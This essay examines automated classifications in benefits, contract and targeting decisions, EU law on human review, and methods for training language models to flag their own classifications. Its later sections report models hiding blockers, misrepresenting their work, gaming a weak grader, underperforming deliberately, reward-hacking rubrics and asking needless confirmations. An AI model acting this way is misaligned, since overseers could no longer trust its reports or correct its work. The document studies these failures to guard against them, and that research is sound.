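
Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives the claimant some of these protections. It covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would normally need an authorising law, and that law must at least give the claimant the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to challenge the decision.

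An agency might reply that its software only advises. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to remove entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

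The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

Much like that bank, a reviewer who receives "High risk: 0.93" is supposed to answer for a decision she can't explain.

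The ruling doesn't make every score a decision, because the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA and the banks were also separate organisations, and a court might treat a reviewer inside the same agency differently. Still, an agency whose staff cut payments almost every time the software suggests it would be unwise to rely on calling the software's output "advice". Showing that the software is usually right would not obviously help either, since the court's reasoning was based on reliance rather than accuracy.

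A later case concerned how much the person must be told. An algorithm had rated a woman too great a financial risk for a phone contract, and the company cited trade secrets when she asked why. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, the court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, detailed enough for her to exercise her other rights, such as contesting the result.

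The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text did not include the change.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a high-risk system must be provided in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

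Article 14 thus covers rejection and stopping, but doesn't mention reclassifying, correcting the source record or reopening similar cases. It also doesn't prescribe what a flag should contain. A flag that reads only "High risk: 0.93" would fit badly with the duty to make outputs interpretable, though a provider might argue that a good manual explains the score well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on providers, the companies that supply the systems, for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn reviewers against over-reliance, but the agency that bought the system decides how long they get for each case.

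The European Commission's *Article 86* separately entitles the person affected by a decision to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The person has to ask for the explanation. BEUC wants organisations to provide it without being asked, which would help claimants who don't know that software was involved.

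These rules apply on different dates. A benefits system falls under access to essential services, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Annex III covers.

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 14, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
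| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on its wording, with a complication |

Article 86 depends on a classification that isn't yet in force. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86. So people have apparently had a right to explanations about high-risk systems since August 2026, though the rules defining those systems don't apply until December 2027. A claimant could try to use that right now, but Article 22 of the GDPR is a safer basis if her case was fully automated.

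Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the postponement, systems already in use before the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installed the tenancy software in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore wait more than three years before it had to comply with Article 14.

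### Are full flags too slow?

Reading the flags is a small part of the work, even for an office that has thousands to review. The full nine-field flag in the example has fewer than 150 words and takes about a minute to read. Searching the register and phoning the claimant take much longer, and a shorter flag saves that time only if the reviewer skips those checks.

A layered display is still a sensible design, though it hasn't been proven to help. The first screen could show the class, the action, the main evidence on each side, what nobody has checked and the deadline. The documents, the full legal definition and the breakdown of similar flags could be one click away. Since studies have found that few people open the sources behind an AI's answer, anything that might clear the claimant should be on the first screen.

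Flags can also be shorter when the action is milder. If the software proposes only a phone call, the reviewer needs the question to ask and the reason for it. A platform that removes millions of posts can't write a full flag for each, which is tolerable for most posts because a moderator can restore them. Nobody can undo an air strike, so each target needs a full flag and the reviewer needs time to check it, however long the list is.

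When flags need full review, the system should raise no more of them than reviewers can handle. If a fraud office has 400 hours of reviewers' time and a proper review takes 15 minutes, it can handle 1,600 cases. In the worked example of benefit fraud, the original threshold produced 10,890 flags and the stricter one 1,599. Only the stricter threshold is within the office's capacity, so unless it pays for more reviewers, the office has to accept missing more fraud.

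If the office keeps the original threshold and the same staff, each flag gets about two minutes. Outsiders may never learn how brief the reviews are, because official rules don't consistently require organisations to report the relevant figures. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for human oversight but are inconsistent about whether organisations should report how cases are sent to review. An agency could publish the number of flags, the hours available to review them and the number that expired unanswered.

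## What should a language model do about classifications nobody asked it to make?

An agency that buys software to find undeclared partners knows it is buying a classifier, so it can specify what each flag must contain. A general-purpose language model also classifies people when someone only asks it to shorten or tidy something. When it summarizes 200 tips to a hotline, it may describe somebody's neighbour as suspicious. When an office asks it to clean a contact list, it may merge the entries for a father and son who are both listed as J. Novak at the same address, so that the son stops getting letters.

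Requests like these use words such as "main", "duplicate" and "urgent", which have no fixed meaning. The model has to choose a criterion for each, and the finished document usually contains the resulting classifications but not the criteria.

### Forty complaints and twelve inspections

Suppose a city's housing office has 40 complaints from tenants and enough inspectors to visit 12 addresses next week. An employee gives a language model the complaints and asks it to plan the inspections. A silent answer might read:

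> Here is next week's schedule. Inspectors should start on Monday with the smell of gas at 8 Mill Lane. The other 11 visits follow in order of urgency. The remaining complaints can wait.

To write this schedule, the model had to classify all 40 complaints. A better answer would add a short table to the schedule.

| Class | Criterion | Complaints | Worth checking |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Urgent | Gas, fire risk or no heating | 12 | Mould in a baby's bedroom (no. 17) didn't qualify |
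| Duplicate | Same building, same problem | 5, merged with others | Nos. 9 and 31 report leaks on different floors |
| Unreliable | Anonymous, no flat number | 2, left out | Both concern the same landlord |
| Can wait | Everything else | 21 | Three of the problems have lasted over a month |

The two anonymous complaints might come from one person with a grudge, or from two tenants who are afraid of eviction. An employee who knows the landlord may be able to tell, but she has no reason to look if the answer doesn't mention how the model classified them. She can also change a criterion. If she decides that mould in a child's bedroom is urgent, the model can sort all 40 complaints again, which may correct cases she hasn't read.

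The counts add up to 40, so no complaint is missing. They don't prove that the model used the criteria in the table, but the employee can open a few of the 21 waiting complaints to see whether they fit. The table can be much shorter than a full flag because the usual consequence is only a later visit.

### "Munchable" contracts

In March 2025, a language model helped sort contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans and pays them benefits. Someone had asked for the main classification, but it depended on several others that the instructions did not define.

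President Trump had given federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the effort through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. According to ProPublica, which obtained the code, he took until his second day to finish the first version of a script that labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly do without them.

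ProPublica explains in a separate analysis of the prompts that the script ran the model twice, first to extract details such as the contract's value and then to judge whether the contract was munchable. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had a contract for.

The prompt in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* first instructed the model to spare medical record systems and other technology that directly supported patient care. Later parts described direct patient care in some detail, gave examples of "soft services" and listed jobs that VA staff could supposedly take over. But the prompt didn't define "core medical/benefits" or what made a consultant necessary. It also didn't define the diversity programmes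 the model was supposed to cancel, or provide any information about normal prices, even though the model had to judge whether prices were reasonable.

The model made some glaring mistakes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It labelled office internet services munchable because they were several steps removed from patient care and staff could "likely" provide them. It also labelled a core part of the VA's purchasing system munchable.

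For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field and still chose "munchable", assuming the contract was for administrative support. It was actually for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model disclosed its assumption in the written justification, but anyone who sorted the list by label would have treated this contract like one whose details the model had found. The script needed a separate label for "cannot tell from this text", so that anyone using the list would see the doubt.

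A different problem with the contract values was that 1,100 contracts had the same one, for a total that would have exceeded $37 billion. The model handled each contract separately, so no single justification could reveal the repetition. A count of how many contracts had each value would have made the mistake obvious, but the person who writes the script has to ask for it.

DOGE staff revised the prompt after looking at earlier results. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag, so it seems nobody added a rule after finding a contract the model had wrongly flagged.

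Accounts of the human review differ. Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". The VA said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't tell who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters. It's unclear whether the people who reviewed the script's output faced the same limits. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the wrong values, which suggests that someone checked at least those.

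The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. ProPublica reported that the VA put its total cancellations at nearly 600 and that Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655. The overlap doesn't prove that the script caused any of the cancellations, because staff may have had other reasons.

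GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that nobody had disclosed the use of AI to choose contracts. Lavingia had posted a version of the script online in late March, and some contractors who found it wrote to ask why they had lost their contracts. Contractors who hadn't seen the code would have had no reason to ask whether a model had read only the first few pages of their contracts.

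### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force tested AI tools that proposed which aircraft and weapon to use against a target. Six company teams and one Air Force team built the tools, and crews who used them competed against crews who didn't. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three.

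Some of the ten wouldn't have worked, though the general didn't say how many. In one, the software had matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloud and bad weather. He blamed such mistakes partly on the short preparation time in a two-week exercise, and expected that a human would have to check the proposals for the foreseeable future.

When software proposes a plan for an infrared weapon, it implicitly classifies the weather as suitable. If it added "assumes clear skies over the target", an officer with a forecast could reject a bad plan in seconds. Otherwise, the officer has to think of everything that might rule the plan out. A crew could spend about 95 seconds checking each of the ten plans, long enough to look at a forecast, before it lost its time advantage over the crew without AI.

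The War Zone doesn't say whether these tools were language models. For the next experiment, the Air Force planned to have machines help show the risks, gains and losses of each course of action. Any system that ranks plans this way needs a rule for what counts as a loss, and an officer who sees only the ranking can't question that rule. Language models were already doing related work in 2026, when Maven used Claude to summarise documents during the war in Iran. A model that describes one site as "key" in a summary and leaves out another has begun to rank targets, even if nobody asked for a ranking.

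### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells them to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user’s intent and goals", ask questions where appropriate, express uncertainty, and control side effects (OpenAI, 2025). In an article about the Model Spec, OpenAI adds that a model working as an agent (taking actions by itself) should fill in missing details while limiting its effects on the real world.

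These duties cover only part of the problem. In the housing example, the employee clearly wants the most urgent problems dealt with first, but the assumptions about tenants are doubtful. The model might also have high confidence that an anonymous complaint without a flat number meets its criterion for "unreliable", and so report no uncertainty, even though the criterion itself is doubtful. Leaving a complaint out of a schedule may not look like a side effect, because it has no effect until the inspectors go somewhere else.

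Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is, and to share relevant information by default. During long tasks, it asks Claude to avoid waits that hold up the work, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for approval is most likely to be worth the delay. Making choices clear comes closest to what the housing office needs, but Claude still has to recognise that it has made a choice worth mentioning.

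OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a newer model, describes a similar approach. Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can continue with other work while it waits. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on "consequential decisions", a term the announcement doesn't define. A purchase is an obvious candidate, but it is easy to overlook that merging the records of two people named J. Novak could be one too.

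Written rules about when to pause can help. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. In some runs, the model was given a policy on when to get the user's approval.

| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
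| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped the older model far more than Astra, partly because Astra had fewer mistakes left to prevent. But it only lists actions that need approval, such as buying something or sending certain messages. It might stop a model from emailing a landlord about a complaint, but it wouldn't obviously apply when the model drops two complaints from a schedule. A housing office that wants to hear about dropped complaints would have to add that to the policy.

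### Missing files and finished reports

A model can also fail to mention that something prevented it from doing the work properly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI evidently takes such omissions seriously, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

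The result was partly a step back, because GPT-6 Astra had done much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on related tests. Sol failed to report a broken search tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra, and misrepresented its coding work four times as often. An office that has tested one version of a model for omissions therefore can't assume that the next version will be at least as open.

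Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports, is more pessimistic. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading over time and the challenge grows. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in actual use. That is a good reason to distrust small improvements, but it gives less reason to doubt the rise in omissions, since a model that knows it is being tested would be expected to look better than usual.

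A model can turn a missing file into a classification. If a tenant's photographs won't open, it may class the complaint as unsupported, and the employee will think the tenant sent no evidence. Much the same happened with the ceiling lifts, where a lack of information led to the label "munchable".

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Those instructions don't automatically apply when an agency uses the model in its own software, so the agency should write its own and test them there. The housing office could add: "List every file you could not open, every item you left out or merged, and the rule you used." This takes very little effort to try, but OpenAI's result concerned obstacles, and an instruction may work less well for classifications that the model doesn't identify as classifications.

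### When should the model interrupt?

The right response depends on whether another reasonable classification would change what happens to someone, and whether a person can still correct the model's classification before it causes harm.

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It could change a serious outcome, and the model is about to act | Ask first | Deleting a "duplicate" from the only copy of a patient list |
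| It could change an outcome, but someone will read the result before acting | Note it beside the result | Leaving two complaints off an inspection schedule |
| It would make no practical difference | Stay silent | Merging two identical entries when the office keeps the old list |

The same merge can belong in different rows, depending on whether the old contact list is kept. The office can use the old list to restore the younger Novak when he complains, but if the model overwrites the only copy, his details are gone and nobody may remember that he was on the list. A model that saves the original can therefore avoid many interruptions.

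A model can ask about a classification without delaying its other work. The housing model can immediately schedule a visit for the gas leak, then ask about the anonymous complaints while it plans the other visits. If nobody answers, it should list the two complaints with those that can wait rather than discard them, so that an employee may still find them.

Asking a reviewer about every classification would soon become useless. Suppose a model handles 500 files a day and makes ten small classifications in each. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 5,000 notes would need almost 14 hours to read them. If only 20 of the classifications are seriously wrong, she will probably start skimming long before she finds them all, much like the students who missed rare cancerous cells.

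If the model instead noted only the classifications that might change an outcome, it might write 150 notes, which take 25 minutes to read. These would perhaps include 16 of the 20 serious mistakes and leave out the other four, so the model should also save the full list of classifications where staff can search it after a complaint or check a random sample. Where the office can estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, it can set the cutoff for notes with the same rule that platforms can use to decide which posts to send to moderators.

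Developers have their own reason to discourage needless questions. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviour, it included a test for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". A model that asks permission for everything may look careful while leaving the work to the user. But if developers penalise questions too heavily, the model may also stop asking the few that matter. (How to train for the difference is a matter for the next section.)

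A specific note, such as "I left out complaints 12 and 26 because they were anonymous," tells the reader where to look. A standard warning such as "this summary may omit relevant information" is slightly shorter but is no substitute, because it's true of every summary.

Software often has no place for a note at the end. The VA script turned each contract into entries on a list, and a program that reads only the label column will ignore an explanation in the next column. If a model has doubts that should stop an action, it therefore needs to be able to enter a value such as "needs review", instead of "yes" or "no", in the column that triggers the action.

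Notes about people can also harm them. If a model ends a summary of tips with "I considered Anna Weber suspicious but left her out", it has put her name in a document about suspects, and the next reader may copy her name into another. The model should instead write "I left out tip 84 because it contained only a rumour". A reviewer with access to the original can then check tip 84, and other readers of the summary learn nothing about Weber.

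## How could a model be trained to flag its own classifications?

No published study appears to train a language model to notice that it has classified something, judge whether that matters, and then give a reviewer its criterion and the evidence for and against the classification. Researchers have trained models to do parts of this, such as stating a calibrated confidence, handing a decision to a human, and reporting their own shortcuts. A developer would have to combine these methods to train the full behavior.

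Instructions take less effort than training, but they work unevenly. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small Qwen model pairs of documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any disagreement. It mentioned the conflict only 35.3% of the time. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each log ended with a question the model couldn't answer because the query for the needed data never returned. The model didn't mention this problem in 73 of its answers. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut the omissions to 9, but most answers then mentioned the gap and still relied on the old data.

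The model could recognise the problem, because when Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, it correctly answered yes for every log. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that turn questions into database queries. These models can usually work out both readings of an ambiguous question, but they lack the habit of reporting the second one, and training might supply it.

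### A penalty that makes honest confidence pay

Suppose a model classes a claimant as living with a partner, and the label has a probability *p* of being right. The model states a confidence *q*. Developers then look up the correct answer and charge the model a Brier penalty, the squared gap between *q* and the outcome. The expected penalty is

*L*(*q*) = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Differentiating with respect to *q* gives

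*L*′(*q*) = −2*p*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*q* − *p*).

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the penalty is smallest at *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Misstating the confidence adds exactly (*q* − *p*)² to the expected penalty. If the label has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9. The overconfident answer scores better whenever the label happens to be right, but its total penalty is higher over thousands of cases.

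Now suppose developers give one point for a right label and nothing for a wrong one. The model earns 0.6 points on average whether it states 60% or 100%, because its stated confidence, *q*, doesn't affect the reward. Guessing also never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Popular benchmarks have the same flaw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests on influential leaderboards and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

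The Brier penalty can't be the whole reward either, because a model can avoid it by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If a model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its average score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model scores best by choosing the most likely answer and honestly reporting its chance of being right.

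Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
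| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the trained task by about one percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. In a separate run on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Requiring the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty first helped much less, reducing its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

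On unfamiliar tasks, however, the error was still 0.21. That is too high for benefits review, so an agency would need to train or recalibrate the model on its own cases.

The size of the penalty also matters. If developers double it, an honest model expects *p*(2*p* − 1) points, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On hard questions, the model then does better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with zero confidence, which scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. On the hardest questions in a set much like Damani's, a small model got 20% right with the single penalty and under 10% with the double one. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced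 accuracy to almost zero on another.

A classifier that sorts questions into 21 policy topics can nearly always avoid making a real judgment by choosing a topic that is certainly wrong, but a classifier that can only choose between "fraud" and "honest" has no certainly wrong answer to choose.

*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that developers who know the correct label can apply a proper scoring rule directly, which avoids the random noise of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Applying the rule directly is probably simpler for a plain classifier with good labels.

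### When to hand over, and why

A model with a good estimate of its own accuracy still has to decide when to escalate to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models made this decision on loan applications, hotel bookings, toxic comments and film recommendations. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as having a human review the case, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. By default, some models acted on their own when that chance was little more than 50%, while others tended to escalate even when it was over 90%. A model's size didn't predict which it would do.

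The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read off the expected accuracy and compare the two costs. Before training, the model made the right choice 62% of the time at the four-to-one ratio. Afterwards, it was right almost every time across a range of cost ratios, including on film recommendations, which were not in the training examples.

This result depended on each prompt stating how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and its accuracy fell to about 84%. The decision rule is easy to teach, but estimating a prediction's likely accuracy is hard. Calibration training could help with that.

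The flag should also give the reason for the doubt. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let a moderation model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear definitions to improve the rules. They also trained a separate, much simpler model to predict from these answers and several confidence signals whether the moderation model was wrong. An agency could add such a predictor to a commercial model that it can't retrain. Step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence in this study, but reasoning about uncertainty helped in Damani and colleagues' study, so developers should test the effect of reasoning on their own task.

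### Confessions

Calibration training can't teach a model to mention a complaint it quietly dropped from a schedule. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that comes closer. After the model answers, a system message requests a "confession", a second output that lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, analyses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or "tough judgement calls". A separate grading model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

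The list of judgement calls is a natural place for classifications, such as the housing model's decision to treat two anonymous complaints as unreliable.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model failed to admit must be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to admit 8.8% of its violations.

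In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both outputs. The task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the grader more and more often. Its confessions still became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, think this happened because the truth was easier to support. If the grader accepts a false denial half the time, the model scores better by being honest as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time. The grader usually will, because it only has to count the words in one sentence.

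That argument is much weaker when the model reports that it had nothing to admit. To check "I made no judgement calls", a grader has to go through the whole task again. In Rocchia's experiment, the model was asked, though not trained, to add a structured record with a section for unresolved items. In about 70% of the logs, it declared that nothing was unresolved while the query was still missing. It never used the record to disclose a gap that it had left out of the accompanying answer. Software can catch some false declarations by comparing the task's inputs with its outputs. If the housing office supplied 40 complaints and the plan accounts for only 38, the model must explain the other two in its report.

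OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't recognised. When a model makes classifications nobody asked for, the usual problem may be that it doesn't recognise them. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be honest about everything in the report but not about questions nobody thought to ask. A request for a confession should therefore include specific questions about which items the model left out, merged or labelled.

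Training also made one result look worse. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. In the housing office, the equivalent would be a note that lists the two dropped complaints but not the criterion for dropping them.

Confessions come after the answer, so an agency would have to hold any action until a reviewer had read the report. The training could also affect the model's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids that by confining the training for honest reporting to an add-on that is switched off during the main task. It also describes earlier research in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes became more likely to admit hidden objectives. That gives some hope that a model that learned to report in one kind of office would also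 do so in another.

### A small set of matched cases

Experienced caseworkers could teach the remaining skills by writing example answers with good flags, but these demonstrations alone may not be enough. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that demonstrations taught models to detect what had influenced an answer but not to state it. Reinforcement learning did get models to disclose these influences, but their explanations became shorter and could leave out context that a reviewer needs.

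For both kinds of training, the cases should come in pairs that differ in one respect.

| Task | Flag warranted | No flag warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Merge contacts and delete the old list | Two entries for J. Novak have different birth dates | Both have the same birth date and phone number |
| Plan housing inspections | A tenant's photographs won't open | The photographs open and clearly show a gas leak |
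| Check who lives with a claimant | A man stays three nights a week, and the rules don't cover that | The rules state that three nights a week doesn't count |
| Process tips to a hotline | Investigators will use a summary to choose whom to visit | The office only wants the number of tips per month |

In the hotline pair, the tips are identical and only their use differs, so the model has to consider the consequences as well as the evidence.

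A first version might have 300 pairs, with 200 for training and 100 for testing. Both halves of a pair should stay in the same set, and one type of task should appear only in the test set, to show whether the model's flagging transfers to new types of task. Two caseworkers should judge each case independently. If they disagree about whether a case needs a flag, it's a bad example of either answer.

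A model that flags everything gets half of the paired cases right, as does one that flags nothing, but both score zero if a pair counts only when the model handles both halves correctly. Rocchia built a similar control by having another model rewrite each log so that the missing query returned its data. Software then checked that the important parts hadn't changed. Among 400 answers to these complete logs, the grader found no false reports of missing data, so the problem in that experiment was failure to flag missing data.

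Half the cases in such a dataset need a flag. In real work these cases are much rarer, as with benefit fraud, so a model that does well in the test could still raise mostly needless flags. Developers need to test the model separately on a realistic mix of cases before they release it.

### What to reward

Graders can check the content of a flag against a rubric, a list of criteria with points. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a strict version to study customer-service agents in *Thinking Is Not Telling*. They credited an agent with disclosing a constraint or a consequence only if they could quote the words from its reply. More private reasoning didn't reliably make the agents disclose more. For classifications, the rubric could require the flag to name the class, state its criterion, and quote the best evidence against the classification. Software could then confirm that the quotation appears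 in the file.

Scoring a flag by adding up rubric points is risky. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical models that missed the one decision that mattered and made up the points with unrequested advice. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters. A housing model could likewise earn most of the points with a well-sourced note about a trivial merge while dropping two tenants' complaints. The rubric should give no credit for anything else unless the flag identifies the classification that could change the outcome.

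Training should penalize needless flags, because otherwise the model would score best by flagging everything. Suppose a warranted flag earns one point, a needless one loses *c* points, and not flagging earns nothing. If a flag has probability *s* of being warranted, flagging raises the expected score when *s* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 1 sets the cutoff at 50%, and a penalty of 0.25 sets it at 20%, which might suit cases where a mistake could cost someone a month's rent. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* proposes a similar reward, with credit for reporting both readings of an ambiguous question and a penalty for every alternative added to a clear one.

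Some models start out too ready to admit faults. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four kinds of behaviour, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A penalty for flagging that suits one model may therefore be too low for another.

A model can also avoid the penalty by hedging with statements that are always true, such as "some details may need checking". Matched pairs can be used to test for this, with a hedge getting no reward if it would be just as true in the other half of the pair. Vague numbers are easier to deal with because the Brier penalty already covers them. A model that always states 50% when its true chance is 95% adds about 0.20 to its expected penalty.

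Reasons written to please the grader are harder to prevent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and sheer length among the tricks that models learn. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models also satisfied only half of a two-part criterion, or got credit for points they had only implied. A developer should therefore check separately whether the model states the criterion and whether it gives contrary evidence, and require both.

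A better grader reduces the problem but doesn't end it. In the same study, when the rubric omitted important faults, strong graders who used it preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make such tricks less profitable by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. It would also help to have caseworkers who have never seen the rubric compare flags from before and after training. (A convincing reason may still not be the real one, which is a matter for the next section.)

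Later training can undo the habit of flagging. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning. Developers should repeat the matched-case test after every round of training, even rounds meant to improve something else.

### Why a reviewer's approval is a poor label

All these rewards need a correct answer to compare with the model's, and the easiest source to use is the record of reviewers' decisions. But a proper scoring rule only trains a model to state how likely its answer is to be counted as right by its developers. In the worked example of benefit fraud, about 8% of flags are right. Suppose that hurried reviewers approve 95% of them and developers treat each approval as proof that the flag was right. The model would then minimize its expected penalty by stating 95% confidence. Stating the true 8% would add about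 0.76 to that penalty on every flag. The next reviewers would see 95% on their screens and have even more reason to approve.

Training on approvals also rewards flags for looking convincing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people who checked the work of computer-using agents. Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors, but a reasonable-looking process could give them false confidence. A rejection with a specific, documented reason is therefore a better label than a click on "approve", because the reviewer had to identify a problem. But reviewers sometimes reject good flags, and a model trained only on rejections would learn those mistakes too.

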